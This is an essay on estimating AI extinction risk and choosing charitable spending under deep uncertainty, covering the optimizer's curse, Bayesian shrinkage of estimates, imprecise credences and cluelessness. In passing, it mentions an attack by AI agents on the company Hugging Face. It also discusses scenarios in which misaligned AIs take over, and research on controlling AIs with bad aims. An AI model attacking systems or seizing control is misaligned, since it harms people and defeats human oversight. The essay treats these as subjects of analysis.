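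Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that governments would use high estimates to justify limiting people's freedom, so those who want the limits bear the burden of defending the estimates. This is a reasonable principle for laws. It does not apply to a donor choosing between charities or a mathematician choosing what to work on, and they say that forecasts may help private decision makers. It also does not settle how much a government should spend on safety research, which restricts people only through the taxes that pay for it.

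People who decline to state a probability of extinction can still imply one by how they spend money. Suppose a donor could spend $1 billion on a programme that would remove 1% of the risk of extinction by AI, but gives the money to bed-net charities instead. If only people now alive count, the two options do equal good when the risk is about 0.24%, so the donor has acted as if the risk were lower than that. This reasoning assumes that the donor wants to maximise expected value and should have a single probability in mind. People who reject either assumption need not accept the 0.24% figure.

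Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The comparison shows that institutions can use rough numbers when they have to make a decision, but not that the numbers are accurate. Insurers also have a long record of real attacks to start from, while forecasters of human extinction have no such record.

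Another reader pointed out that even an accurate forecast can be low because it assumes people will work to prevent extinction. A forecast of extinction by asteroid could be close to zero because people would probably notice the asteroid and deflect it. That would not show that nobody needs to look for asteroids, since the forecast is low only because people do look. Forecasters can leave out human action and estimate how often asteroids would hit, but this is harder for AI, because there is no risk without human action and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to satisfy customers. A low forecast from someone who expects a great deal of safety work is therefore no evidence that the work is unnecessary.

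### The dispute over P(doom)

In autumn 2026, public debate over forecasts of extinction often used the term P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had written on social media that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Harford (2026) suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that the post caused a stir partly because it followed an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

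Harford, an economist and journalist, doubts that exchanging P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even if accurate, the forecast could not have shown the company that the demand would be for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a P(doom) of 10% does not show which actions would lower the risk.

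He is more hopeful about forecasts of smaller harms. AIRO's models also forecast the probability that AI will cause losses of at least about a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Such losses are far more common than extinction, so people can compare the forecasts with what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts that people can check, such as the effects of AI on jobs or military spending.

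Checking these forecasts would test the forecaster and might reveal whether harm from AI is growing faster than people expected, but it would be weak evidence about extinction. Ten percent of humanity is 820,000 times as many people as a thousand, and small accidents may have quite different causes from a loss of control over a superintelligent system. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) named slow feedback and the difficulty of finding good short-run substitutes as the main obstacles to forecasting existential risk. The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

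## Adjusting a noisy estimate toward what was likely beforehand

Someone who compares several actions usually chooses the one with the highest estimated value. That estimate is probably too high, even if the person who made it has none of the biases that critics suspect in forecasters of extinction. Suppose a donor compares three programmes that each cost $1 billion and would in fact save 200,000 expected lives each. Each estimate is independently as likely to be 100,000 too high as 100,000 too low, so each is right on average. There is a seven-in-eight chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the donor picks a programme with such an estimate. The highest estimate therefore averages 275,000 lives (7/8 × 300,000 + 1/8 × 100,000), 75,000 more than the programme will save. With ten programmes, the gap is almost 100,000.

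In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that choosing among unbiased estimates is enough to produce it. If three options are all worth zero and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect shrinks when the options really differ. According to the table in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average. If they are three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07.

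In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that a naive estimate of the chosen option will be too optimistic because people select options that look good. Similarly, the builder who bids lowest for a contract has probably underestimated the cost. Gelman stresses that the choice itself is not necessarily wrong. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet.

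The decision itself can go wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" programmes and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. The speculative programmes were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Funding the grounded programme with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

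A donor choosing between bed nets and work on extinction risk is in a similar position. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised this worry about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers. Relying on gut feelings instead of calculation does not help, because gut feelings have errors too, as titotal points out.

### Karnofsky's correction

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues against ranking charities by rough calculations alone. He imagines that he could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and that his wild guess is that $1,000 spent on medical research would save two lives. Ranking the options by these estimates would mean letting the child drown. He thinks people avoid this mistake in ordinary life, where most would trust a restaurant averaging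 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over one with five stars from three.

The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

A charity has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of the error instead. Let the prior be a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let x be an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of s. The posterior mean, which is the expected value after taking the estimate into account, is then

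(μ/σ² + x/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of adjustment, which they called "disciplined skepticism".

In titotal's simulation, the prior mean is zero, so the adjustment multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + (s/σ)²), which is 0.8 for the grounded programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. A grounded estimate of 250 lives becomes 200, and a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. After the adjustment, the choice between the best-looking programme of each kind was right about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

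The weight depends on the ratio of the two spreads, not on the size of the error alone. If the true effects of the speculative programmes had a standard deviation of 400 lives instead of 100, their weight would also be 0.8. People who work on extinction risk often say that their options differ enormously in value. If so, an imprecise estimate still helps tell the good ones from the bad.

### How much of a huge estimate survives

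Measure the value of an action in units of what a typical use of the same money achieves, and take a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth 1,000, with an error of 1,000. The posterior mean is

(1 + 1,000/1,000²) / (1 + 1/1,000²) ≈ 1.001

The estimate has almost no effect on the adjusted value, and a larger estimate has even less if its error grows with it. An estimate of a million with an error of a million gives an adjusted value of 1.000001. Karnofsky contrasts this with the argument that a large enough stake makes the expected value high even if the calculation is 99.99% likely to be wrong. In that argument, the expected value is at least 0.0001 times the estimate, so it grows without limit as the estimate grows.

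But a bell curve around 1 makes values of 1,000 impossible for practical purposes, so the conclusion was already in the prior. Suppose instead that the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. About two-thirds of actions are then worth between 0.1 and 10, and about one in 44 is worth more than 100. Someone estimates that an action is worth a million (10⁶), with an error of two powers of ten. The formula now applies to the powers of ten:

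(0/1² + 6/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 1.5/1.25 = 1.2

The median value is 10^1.2, or about 16. The variance of the exponent is 1/1.25 = 0.8, which raises the mean to about 130. The adjustment removes nearly all of the original estimate, but the action still looks about 130 times as good as a typical use of the money.

The answer depends heavily on the prior's tail, which is the part that describes very high values:

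| Prior | Chance beforehand of a value above a million | Expected value after an estimate of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | Effectively zero | 1.000001 |
| Log scale, spread of half a power of ten | 2 × 10⁻³³ | 4 |
| Log scale, spread of one power of ten | One in a billion | 130 |
| Power law, in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x | One in a million | 460 |
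| Log scale, spread of two powers of ten | One in 740 | 200,000 |

The error is a million in the top row and two powers of ten in the other rows. Increasing the spread of the log-scale prior from one power of ten to two raises the result about 1,500-fold, and it is hard to tell which spread better describes the world.

Experience counts against the bell-curve prior in the top row. The US Department of Transportation's standard would approve a safety measure that costs up to $14.2 million per death prevented. Malaria nets prevent a death for about $5,500, which makes them about 2,600 times as cost-effective. If we give the most expensive measure the standard would approve a value of 1 and center the bell-curve prior there, the posterior mean for nets would be about 1.01, even if the estimate for them had an error of only 20%. A donor would then have to dismiss good evidence. The log-scale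 prior, with a spread of one power of ten, gives about 2,500 for the same estimate.

Ord made a related objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that a donor should adjust estimates, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But he thought the prior has the wrong shape for cases with very large stakes. He added that even among health programmes, some do harm and others save more money than they cost, and a log scale cannot represent either kind.

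Karnofsky answered this sort of criticism three years later, in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014). He imagines someone who says that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. Karnofsky's best guess is that the claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, which makes 10⁴⁴ expected lives saved. But he is so unsure of this guess that, on a log scale, any figure from almost nothing up to 10⁴⁹ seems about equally likely to him. Such a vague estimate gives him almost no reason to move away from his prior, whether or not the prior has a thin tail.

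That is right, but it protects a donor only if the prior is modest. A log-scale prior with a spread of two powers of ten has a mean of about 40,000 before any estimate. Karnofsky notes that his worked example uses medians because distributions with very fat tails have unrealistically high means. But someone who maximises expected value needs the mean, which is 200,000 in the last row of the table, where the median is only 1,000.

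### Where the prior comes from

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody knows the average good done by charities. Karnofsky points out that it is also unclear which average a donor would need. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all attempts to do good, and each group gives a different prior.

The spread is as hard to settle as the average. In the comments on the 2011 post, David Barry started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100. He assumed that a programme this good is at the edge of the best 5% of its kind. The typical programme then costs $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% differ in cost by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. He thought GiveWell and another charity adviser, Giving What We Can, disagreed mainly about this factor.

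Karnofsky himself relies on judgement. He thinks he draws on many comparisons he could not list, and that a prior built only from what he can name and justify might be much less accurate. His prior for charities is sceptical because, in his experience, the more closely GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

This makes the prior hard for others to check and risks circularity. Karnofsky treats conclusions that offend common sense as a sign that a prior is too weak, and says that strengthening it fixes the problem. Someone who does this whenever a conclusion seems strange will never accept a strange conclusion, even a true one. Karnofsky acknowledges this drawback in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), where he lists ideas that he first resisted and later came to regard as extremely important. One is that aid does more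 good in poor countries than in rich ones, and another is the view held by people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying.

The comparison with past charities is also weaker for extinction than for health. GiveWell can re-examine a health programme and find that it did less than first estimated, but nobody has ever gone back and found that an action cut extinction risk by less than its supporters said. Past failures show that people who want to do good are often too hopeful, which is a reason to doubt any new estimate. But they provide little evidence of how widely the true effects of extinction work vary, and that spread determines how much of an estimate remains after the adjustment.

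In the earlier example, the safety project's five steps multiplied to a risk reduction of one in 11,000. Whether the project still breaks even after adjustment depends on how much similar projects typically achieve and on whether the errors in its steps are related. Suppose the typical $1 billion project of this kind cuts the risk by one in a million, with a spread of one power of ten. The adjusted reduction is about one in 17,000 if the errors in the five steps are independent, and about one in 34,000 if they all point the same way, because the combined error is larger. Both are better than the break-even reduction of one in 41,000. But if the typical project achieves only one in ten million, the adjusted reductions are about one in 29,000 and one in 130,000, so the project falls short of break-even if its errors all point the same way.

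A donor can also make the same correction twice. titotal reports that GiveWell already multiplies the measured gains from deworming by 0.13 because nearly all of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal warns against adding a second adjustment for the optimizer's curse. Similarly, if someone estimating extinction risk had already chosen low probabilities for the chain of five steps because the project seemed too good to be true, shrinking the product of those probabilities would count that doubt again.

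### Implausible claims and their rivals

Thorstad objects to giving the time of perils hypothesis a 1% probability without arguing for it, and his objection has the same structure as Karnofsky's correction. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad starts from a low prior, finds too little evidence to raise it, and so ends with a low credence.

He argues that low credences should be the default because many strong claims about the far future exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If there are 10,000 such claims, their average probability is at most one in 10,000, and a claim needs an argument to justify a higher probability than the others.

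Thorstad compares naming rival scenarios, such as his endless Christmas carols, to an old objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A critic can answer that a different god might punish believers forever, or spare only people named Carol, and the two sides could keep inventing gods indefinitely. Thorstad thinks the solution is to assess how plausible each claim is, which a list of high-stakes possibilities does not do.

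Even Chappell's exception, in which an equally credible rival cancels a high stake, requires a close match. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an action will save 10¹⁶ future lives and a 0.9% chance that it will prevent the same number. The difference of 0.1 percentage points still leaves an expected gain of 10¹³ lives. The stake can therefore still be large when there is a rival, but whether the action is expected to save or lose lives depends on which of two credences is higher, and both have little evidence behind them.

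Very low credences also need justification. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander replies to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who doubted that anyone understands AI risk well enough to tell whether a charity reduces it by a tiny amount or by an amount many orders of magnitude smaller. If nobody can tell, then assuming the smaller amount is also unjustified.

One test of a low credence is to ask what evidence would overturn it. Someone with a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ in a time of perils should need evidence about 10¹⁵ times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false before giving it even odds. That is five independent pieces of evidence, each a thousand times as likely if the hypothesis is true. After one such piece, their credence should be only about 10⁻¹². Someone who would come to believe the hypothesis after one or two such pieces did not have a credence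 of 10⁻¹⁵.

The argument about mutually exclusive claims also applies better to detailed claims than to broad ones. "The risk will fall a good deal within a few centuries" covers many possible futures, so our credence in it is the sum of our credences in each of them. Thorstad accepts that some versions of the hypothesis may be relatively more plausible. But the very large stakes come from the versions in which the risk falls furthest and stays low longest. So the two philosophers, like Karnofsky and his critics, disagree about the tail of a prior, and neither has much evidence about it.

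### One chain of estimates or several lines of reasoning

Karnofsky's 2014 essay contrasts two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes a best guess about each part and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, the person weighs the conclusions of several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. An uncertain perspective gets little weight however extreme its conclusion, so an unreliable argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty counts for no more than an unreliable argument that it is ten times as promising.

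His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make the settlement of space more likely. A sequence thinker cuts the vaccination estimate by half for optimistic evidence and by half again for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter of it. They cut the space estimate by 95% for speculative inputs, 75% for the organisation, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poorer record of such charities, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake it easily could be. A cluster thinker chooses vaccination, because the organisation, expert opinion and the track record all favour it and the calculation for space is too unreliable to outweigh them.

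One badly wrong probability can also ruin an estimate made by multiplying many together. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson, who listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it) to be worthwhile, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of the ten should really be one in 100,000, the product is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky expects unusual plans to look better than they are more often than they look worse, because people miss conditions and overestimate probabilities.

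The precision formula can express part of cluster thinking. The log-scale prior and the estimate of a million together gave an expected value of 130. Adding an independent expert estimate of 1, with an error of one power of ten, lowers the expected value to about 15. Adding instead a second independent calculation that also gives a million, with an error of two powers of ten, raises it to nearly 600. This is why Karnofsky puts so much weight on conclusions that several lines of reasoning support. The lines must be independent of one another, as with the safety arguments for colliders.

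Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments is a disadvantage when some options really are many times better than others. A reader of the 2011 post objected that the best charities may be many orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that unquantified judgement is often insensitive to such differences. Karnofsky accepts much of this. He thinks explicit chains of reasoning are better for discussion, discovering new ideas and understanding a subject deeply, and that the world needs more of them, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice.

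He also does not think his correction rules out work on extinction. In 2014 he wrote that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks promising, and that a donor who knows the people and the issues well enough can be justified in supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success. He objects to a particular chain of reasoning, in which someone has no idea how likely a claim is, gives it a probability that is not very low so as not to seem overconfident, and then multiplies that probability by 10⁵⁰ lives.

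## Decisions when no single probability is justified

Someone who can't say whether a claim has a probability of 1% or 0.1% may conclude that neither number is justified and refuse to pick one, but they still have to decide what to do. Suppose a donor can spend $5 million on a health programme that is sure to save 1,000 lives, or on research meant to make extinction less likely. The donor thinks the research's risk difference, δ, could lie anywhere from −2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and finds no value in that range better supported than the others. At the top of the range, the research saves an expected 82,000 of the 8.2 billion people now alive. At the bottom, it makes extinction slightly more likely, and the expected loss is about 16,000 lives. The break-even value, one in 8.2 million (1.2 × 10⁻⁷), lies inside the range.

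A donor who treated every value in the range as equally likely would use the midpoint, which is worth 32,800 lives, and fund the research. But the donor has no evidence that the values are equally likely.

### Sets of probabilities

An imprecise credence represents a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one number. Greaves presents the idea in *Cluelessness* as a way for a rational person to stay neutral: when the evidence doesn't recommend one credence over certain others, the person keeps them all in the set. Mogensen (2019) makes a similar case in *Maximal cluelessness*, arguing that one exact probability can greatly overstate how much a person knows.

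People often treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assign a single probability to black, the first choice makes sense only if that probability is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third. Someone who instead uses a range of probabilities for black, from zero to two thirds, can consistently make both choices by favouring the bets whose chances they know.

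It is hard to say how wide the set should be. Some theorists hold that if a person has no relevant evidence, their set should include everything from 0 to 1. Rinard objects in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that this can make learning impossible. Suppose an experiment multiplies the odds that a technique works by a thousand. A credence of one in a billion becomes one in a million, but the full range contains credences of one in a trillion and lower, so the set still stretches from 0 to 1 after the experiment. A set that ran from 1% to 50% would narrow to between 91% and 99.9%.

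Mogensen admits that nobody has a workable theory of which set of probabilities a given body of evidence supports. An unknown chance doesn't always call for a wide set. If someone draws a biased coin from an urn in which every coin is matched by another with the opposite bias, the drawn coin could have any bias, but the credence in heads should be exactly one half.

### What the rules recommend

Expected value needs a single probability, so a donor with a set of probabilities needs another rule. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main alternatives. Under E-admissibility, an option is permissible if it is best under at least one probability in the set. Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some rival is better under every probability in the set. The two rules always agree when there are two options. Here they permit both,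 because the set includes values of δ above one in 8.2 million, where the research is better, and values below it, where the health programme is better.

Greaves also considers a much stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if no rival beats it under any probability in the set. Neither the research nor the health programme meets this condition, so the donor has no permissible option.

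Other rules nearly always pick a winner. A donor who goes by the worst case compares the lowest expected values, 1,000 lives saved against 16,400 lost, and funds the health programme. One who goes by the best case funds the research. In between, a donor can give the best case a weight w and the worst case the rest, and fund the research if

82,000w − 16,400(1 − w) > 1,000

which is true when w is above 17.7%.

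E-admissibility and maximality can permit different choices once there is a third option. Suppose the donor could instead fund a campaign for strict laboratory rules. The rules would save 5,000 lives for certain by preventing ordinary accidents, but would also stop other people from doing half as much of the same research as the donor could fund. The campaign is therefore worth 5,000 lives minus half the value of the research.

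| Option | Lives saved if δ = −2 × 10⁻⁶ | Lives saved if δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Research | −16,400 | 82,000 |
| Health programme | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Campaign | 13,200 | −36,000 |

The health programme is now never the best option, because for every value of δ either the research or the campaign saves at least 3,300 lives. But neither is better than the health programme for every value of δ, because each does great harm at one end of the range.

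| Rule | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Either | Research or campaign |
| Maximality | Either | Any of the three |
| Greaves's strict rule | Neither | None |
| Worst case | Health programme | Health programme |
| Best case, or a weight on it above 17.7% | Research | Research |

Troffaes finds the same pattern in a smaller example, with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. A bet that pays the same amount either way has the best worst-case expected payoff and passes maximality, but it is not E-admissible.

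The disagreement disappears if the donor can divide the money. Spending one third on the research and two thirds on the campaign would save 3,333 lives whatever the value of δ, because the effects on extinction risk cancel and leave two thirds of the campaign's 5,000. This beats the health programme at every δ, so maximality rules the health programme out, and the worst-case rule favours the mixture too.

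Each rule has drawbacks. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit the worst-case rule's pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He also cites a proof by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that the worst-case rule can oblige a person to pay to avoid free information. Maximality doesn't create that obligation, but it often gives no guidance, and a single extreme probability in the set can change its verdict. If the donor's range began at 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, maximality would require the research, while at 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ it would permit either option. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a 2026 essay by Magnus Vinding, objects that sets of plausible probabilities have no such sharp boundaries, so a verdict can depend on an arbitrary choice of where to draw them.

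Counting future generations doesn't make the choice easier. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the research's expected effect ranges from 20 billion lives lost to 100 billion saved. The health programme's 1,000 lives are negligible by comparison, but the research is still the better choice only if the best case gets a weight above about 16.7%, almost the same threshold as before. A larger stake multiplies both ends of the range, so it doesn't settle whether δ is positive.

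### How work against extinction could raise the risk

A range that includes harm needs reasons behind it. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives several for research on AI control, which means methods of stopping an AI from doing damage even if it has bad aims. Like better safety mathematics, better control might speed up AI development. Companies that adopt it might worry less about what their systems are trying to do. The field might attract people who would have lowered the risk more by doing other work. The research might also raise other risks, such as a war between great powers with new weapons. Pandemic preparation has a similar problem, since laboratories that study dangerous viruses could let one escape.

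DiGiovanni separates two questions a person would need to answer: whether the action moves the risk in the intended direction without worse side effects, and whether the intended outcome is better. The second question is easy if the goal is to prevent the deaths of people now alive. It is harder if the goal is the best possible future, because a future run by humans with cruel values might be worse than some futures run by AI.

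In a worked example, DiGiovanni assumes that control research could lower the probability that AIs with their own goals take over by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one. The essay acknowledges that these numbers are made up, since its point is that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

It also quotes Greaves and MacAskill's opposite view. They don't think any reasonable set of credences includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. For the donor's $5 million, the bottom of the range would then be above 50 lives saved, counting future lives. If they are right, the research can't do harm in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

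That disagreement matters less for an asteroid survey, because its range can be wide and still lie almost entirely above zero. For research that might also speed up AI, excluding negative values from the range requires justification.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee, and James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are therefore clueless about which actions have the best consequences. Greaves thinks Lenman is right about some cases and wrong about others.

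In her simple cases, someone helps an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of other people's journeys, and eventually which children they conceive and what those children do. These effects are unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their sum is typically about 80 times as large as any one of them. Nobody can know whether helping will turn out better than not helping. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, which comes entirely from the good done to the old lady.

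Greaves calls a case complex when there are reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the other to, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children with bed nets might increase the population, or might reduce it, because parents who expect their children to live have fewer. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they give no reason to treat the two actions as equally likely to have the better effects.

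Mogensen applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which could save a young child's life for about $4,500, and Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 on an experience for a sick child. If future lives count, effects on the far future dominate the comparison, and bed nets might affect the risk of extinction through population, growth or the environment. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a change in that risk of one in ten trillion matters as much, in expectation, as 1,000 deaths. So a reasonable set of probabilities probably includes some on which Make-A-Wish does more good, and someone who follows maximality need not prefer the malaria charity. Mogensen doubts that work to prevent extinction avoids the problem, because there is so little evidence that such work succeeds.

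He doesn't accept the conclusion himself. He is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, gives serious weight to the far future and accurately reflects how little people know.

The problem is much smaller for someone who counts only people now alive. A side effect on extinction risk would have to reach one in 8.2 million to outweigh the 1,000 lives saved by the donor's health programme, and saving 1,000 people seems unlikely to change the risk that much.

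Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, raises a related doubt about whether the long-term future is good at all. The usual calculations assume that the average person will have a good life for 100 million years or more, but the accuracy of experts' political forecasts falls towards chance within about five years. Kruus finds that if people have no idea whether the future's value is positive or negative, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. This strong version treats good and bad futures as evenly balanced, as in Greaves's simple cases. If the arguments about the future are complex instead, the range for its value runs from negative to positive, and so does the range for the value of preventing extinction, even if δ is certainly positive.

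### Consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves and Mogensen are mostly concerned with consequences that people can name but can't weigh. DiGiovanni argues that a deeper problem is that many of an action's important consequences haven't occurred to anyone. For example, someone who had never considered that people might lose control of a powerful AI could reasonably have tried to build one quickly, to protect humanity from other dangers. Considering that one possibility would have made the plan look bad instead of good.

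DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary post also called *Cluelessness*, argues from three premises. First, to prefer one action to another out of impartial concern for everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that its total consequences are better. Second, a person whose understanding of those consequences is coarse enough has no such grounds. Third, everyone's understanding is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern gives no reason to choose any action over any other.

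The argument depends most on the third premise. A description such as "a misaligned AI takes over" covers futures as different as one in which the AI turns everything into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the resources within reach. A person might weight those 80 to 20 or 20 to 80 with no good reason for either. There are also possibilities that nobody has listed, and the listed ones are a biased sample, because people notice ideas that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make their favourite plans look good.

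DiGiovanni argues that people can't assume unknown good and bad effects cancel out in expectation, because discovering a new way for a plan to go wrong should change what they expect of the effects still undiscovered. A reader of the post called this great news, since it seems to mean that people do have some information. But the information only helps if people know whether they tend to overlook benefits or harms, and DiGiovanni doesn't think they do.

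Taken literally, the conclusion implies that impartial concern gives no reason against pressing a button that kills everyone. Chappell and Mogensen have both suggested that when a philosophical argument contradicts something so obvious, the argument is more likely to be wrong. DiGiovanni replies that a judgement about total consequences can't be obvious, because it requires weighing an extremely complicated set of them, and that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still guide people. Appealing to those values preserves the common-sense answer about the button, but it gives up the method that the rest of the calculation depends on.

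DiGiovanni accepts that the argument is weaker for narrower aims. People have good evidence about what helps with everyday goals. Protecting people now alive from extinction this century is an intermediate case, because it excludes most of the far future but still depends on technology that nobody has seen.

One way to decide is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about and compare the options on the rest. Di Giovanni (2025) calls this bracketing in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*. The result depends on which effects are bracketed. A donor who brackets every effect on extinction is left with 1,000 lives from the health programme and nothing from the research, and so funds the health programme. But if the donor brackets only the research's possible side effects, because those are the part they can't assess, the research comes out far ahead.

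### The case for a single number

Precise credences have the advantage that, as Carr (2020) writes, well-understood theories cover how they should fit together, change with evidence and influence preferences. On this view, a person in a complex case settles on a number and maximises expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats cluelessness as having fragile credences, which are single numbers that a little more evidence could easily move.

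Fragility is a reason to find out more. If the donor thinks δ is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of the range, funding the research saves 32,800 lives in expectation. If they could learn which before choosing, they would fund the research in one case and the health programme in the other, saving (82,000 + 1,000)/2 = 41,500 lives in expectation. The information is therefore worth 41,500 − 32,800 = 8,700 lives.

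Adam Elga's 2010 argument against imprecise credences, which Mogensen describes, uses two bets offered in quick succession. Bet A pays $15 if a claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Anyone with a single credence in the claim accepts at least one bet, because A is favourable if that credence is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. But if a person's credences run from 30% to 70%, maximality permits them to decline A and then B, and so to miss the guaranteed $5.

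The donor could make a similar pair of choices. Suppose a foundation offers to pay for the research, and a minute later offers to pay for a campaign twice as large as before. Accepting both would be certain to save 10,000 lives, because their effects on extinction cancel. Maximality permits the donor to refuse the first offer and then the second.

Some critics reply that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice is permissible, so the donor has to consider the whole series. A donor who follows the worst-case rule also gets the certain gain if they plan ahead. They accept the research because they know they will then accept the campaign, which turns a possible loss into a certain gain. DiGiovanni rejects the assumption behind arguments like Elga's, roughly that a person should make each choice as if their earlier ones were irrelevant. Still, Elga's argument shows that applying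 maximality to one choice at a time can lead someone to miss a certain gain.

The worst-case donor's choices don't reveal a hidden credence, although each choice alone can seem to imply a probability, as choosing bed nets over AI safety did. Preferring the health programme to the research would imply a δ below 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. But the donor also prefers the health programme to the original $5 million campaign, which makes sense only if δ is above 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, so no single value fits both choices. DiGiovanni adds that having to choose an option doesn't give a person a reason to think it is better.

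Defenders of precise probabilities object that a donor who chooses this way must be giving something up. They are right if the donor could have divided the money and saved 3,333 lives, but the worst-case rule recommends dividing the money when that option is available. The objection is strongest when the options are offered separately, as in Elga's bets.

### Good enough on many models

Mogensen and Thorstad have defended robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does well enough under many different models instead of the one that does best under a single model. A planner sets a standard, tests each option under a wide range of assumptions, and looks for one that meets the standard under nearly all of them. This method suits cases in which people know what they would accept but can't say which model is right.

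In the donor's case, the answer depends on the standard. If the standard is saving at least 500 lives, the health programme meets it for every value of δ, and the research meets it on about 83% of the range. If the standard is 5,000 lives, the health programme never meets it, and the research meets it on about 78% of the range. If the standard is to avoid any expected loss of life, the donor can put up to 5.7% of the money into the research and the rest into the health programme. With 5.7% in the research, this split saves about 5,700 lives at the top of the range and breaks even at the bottom.

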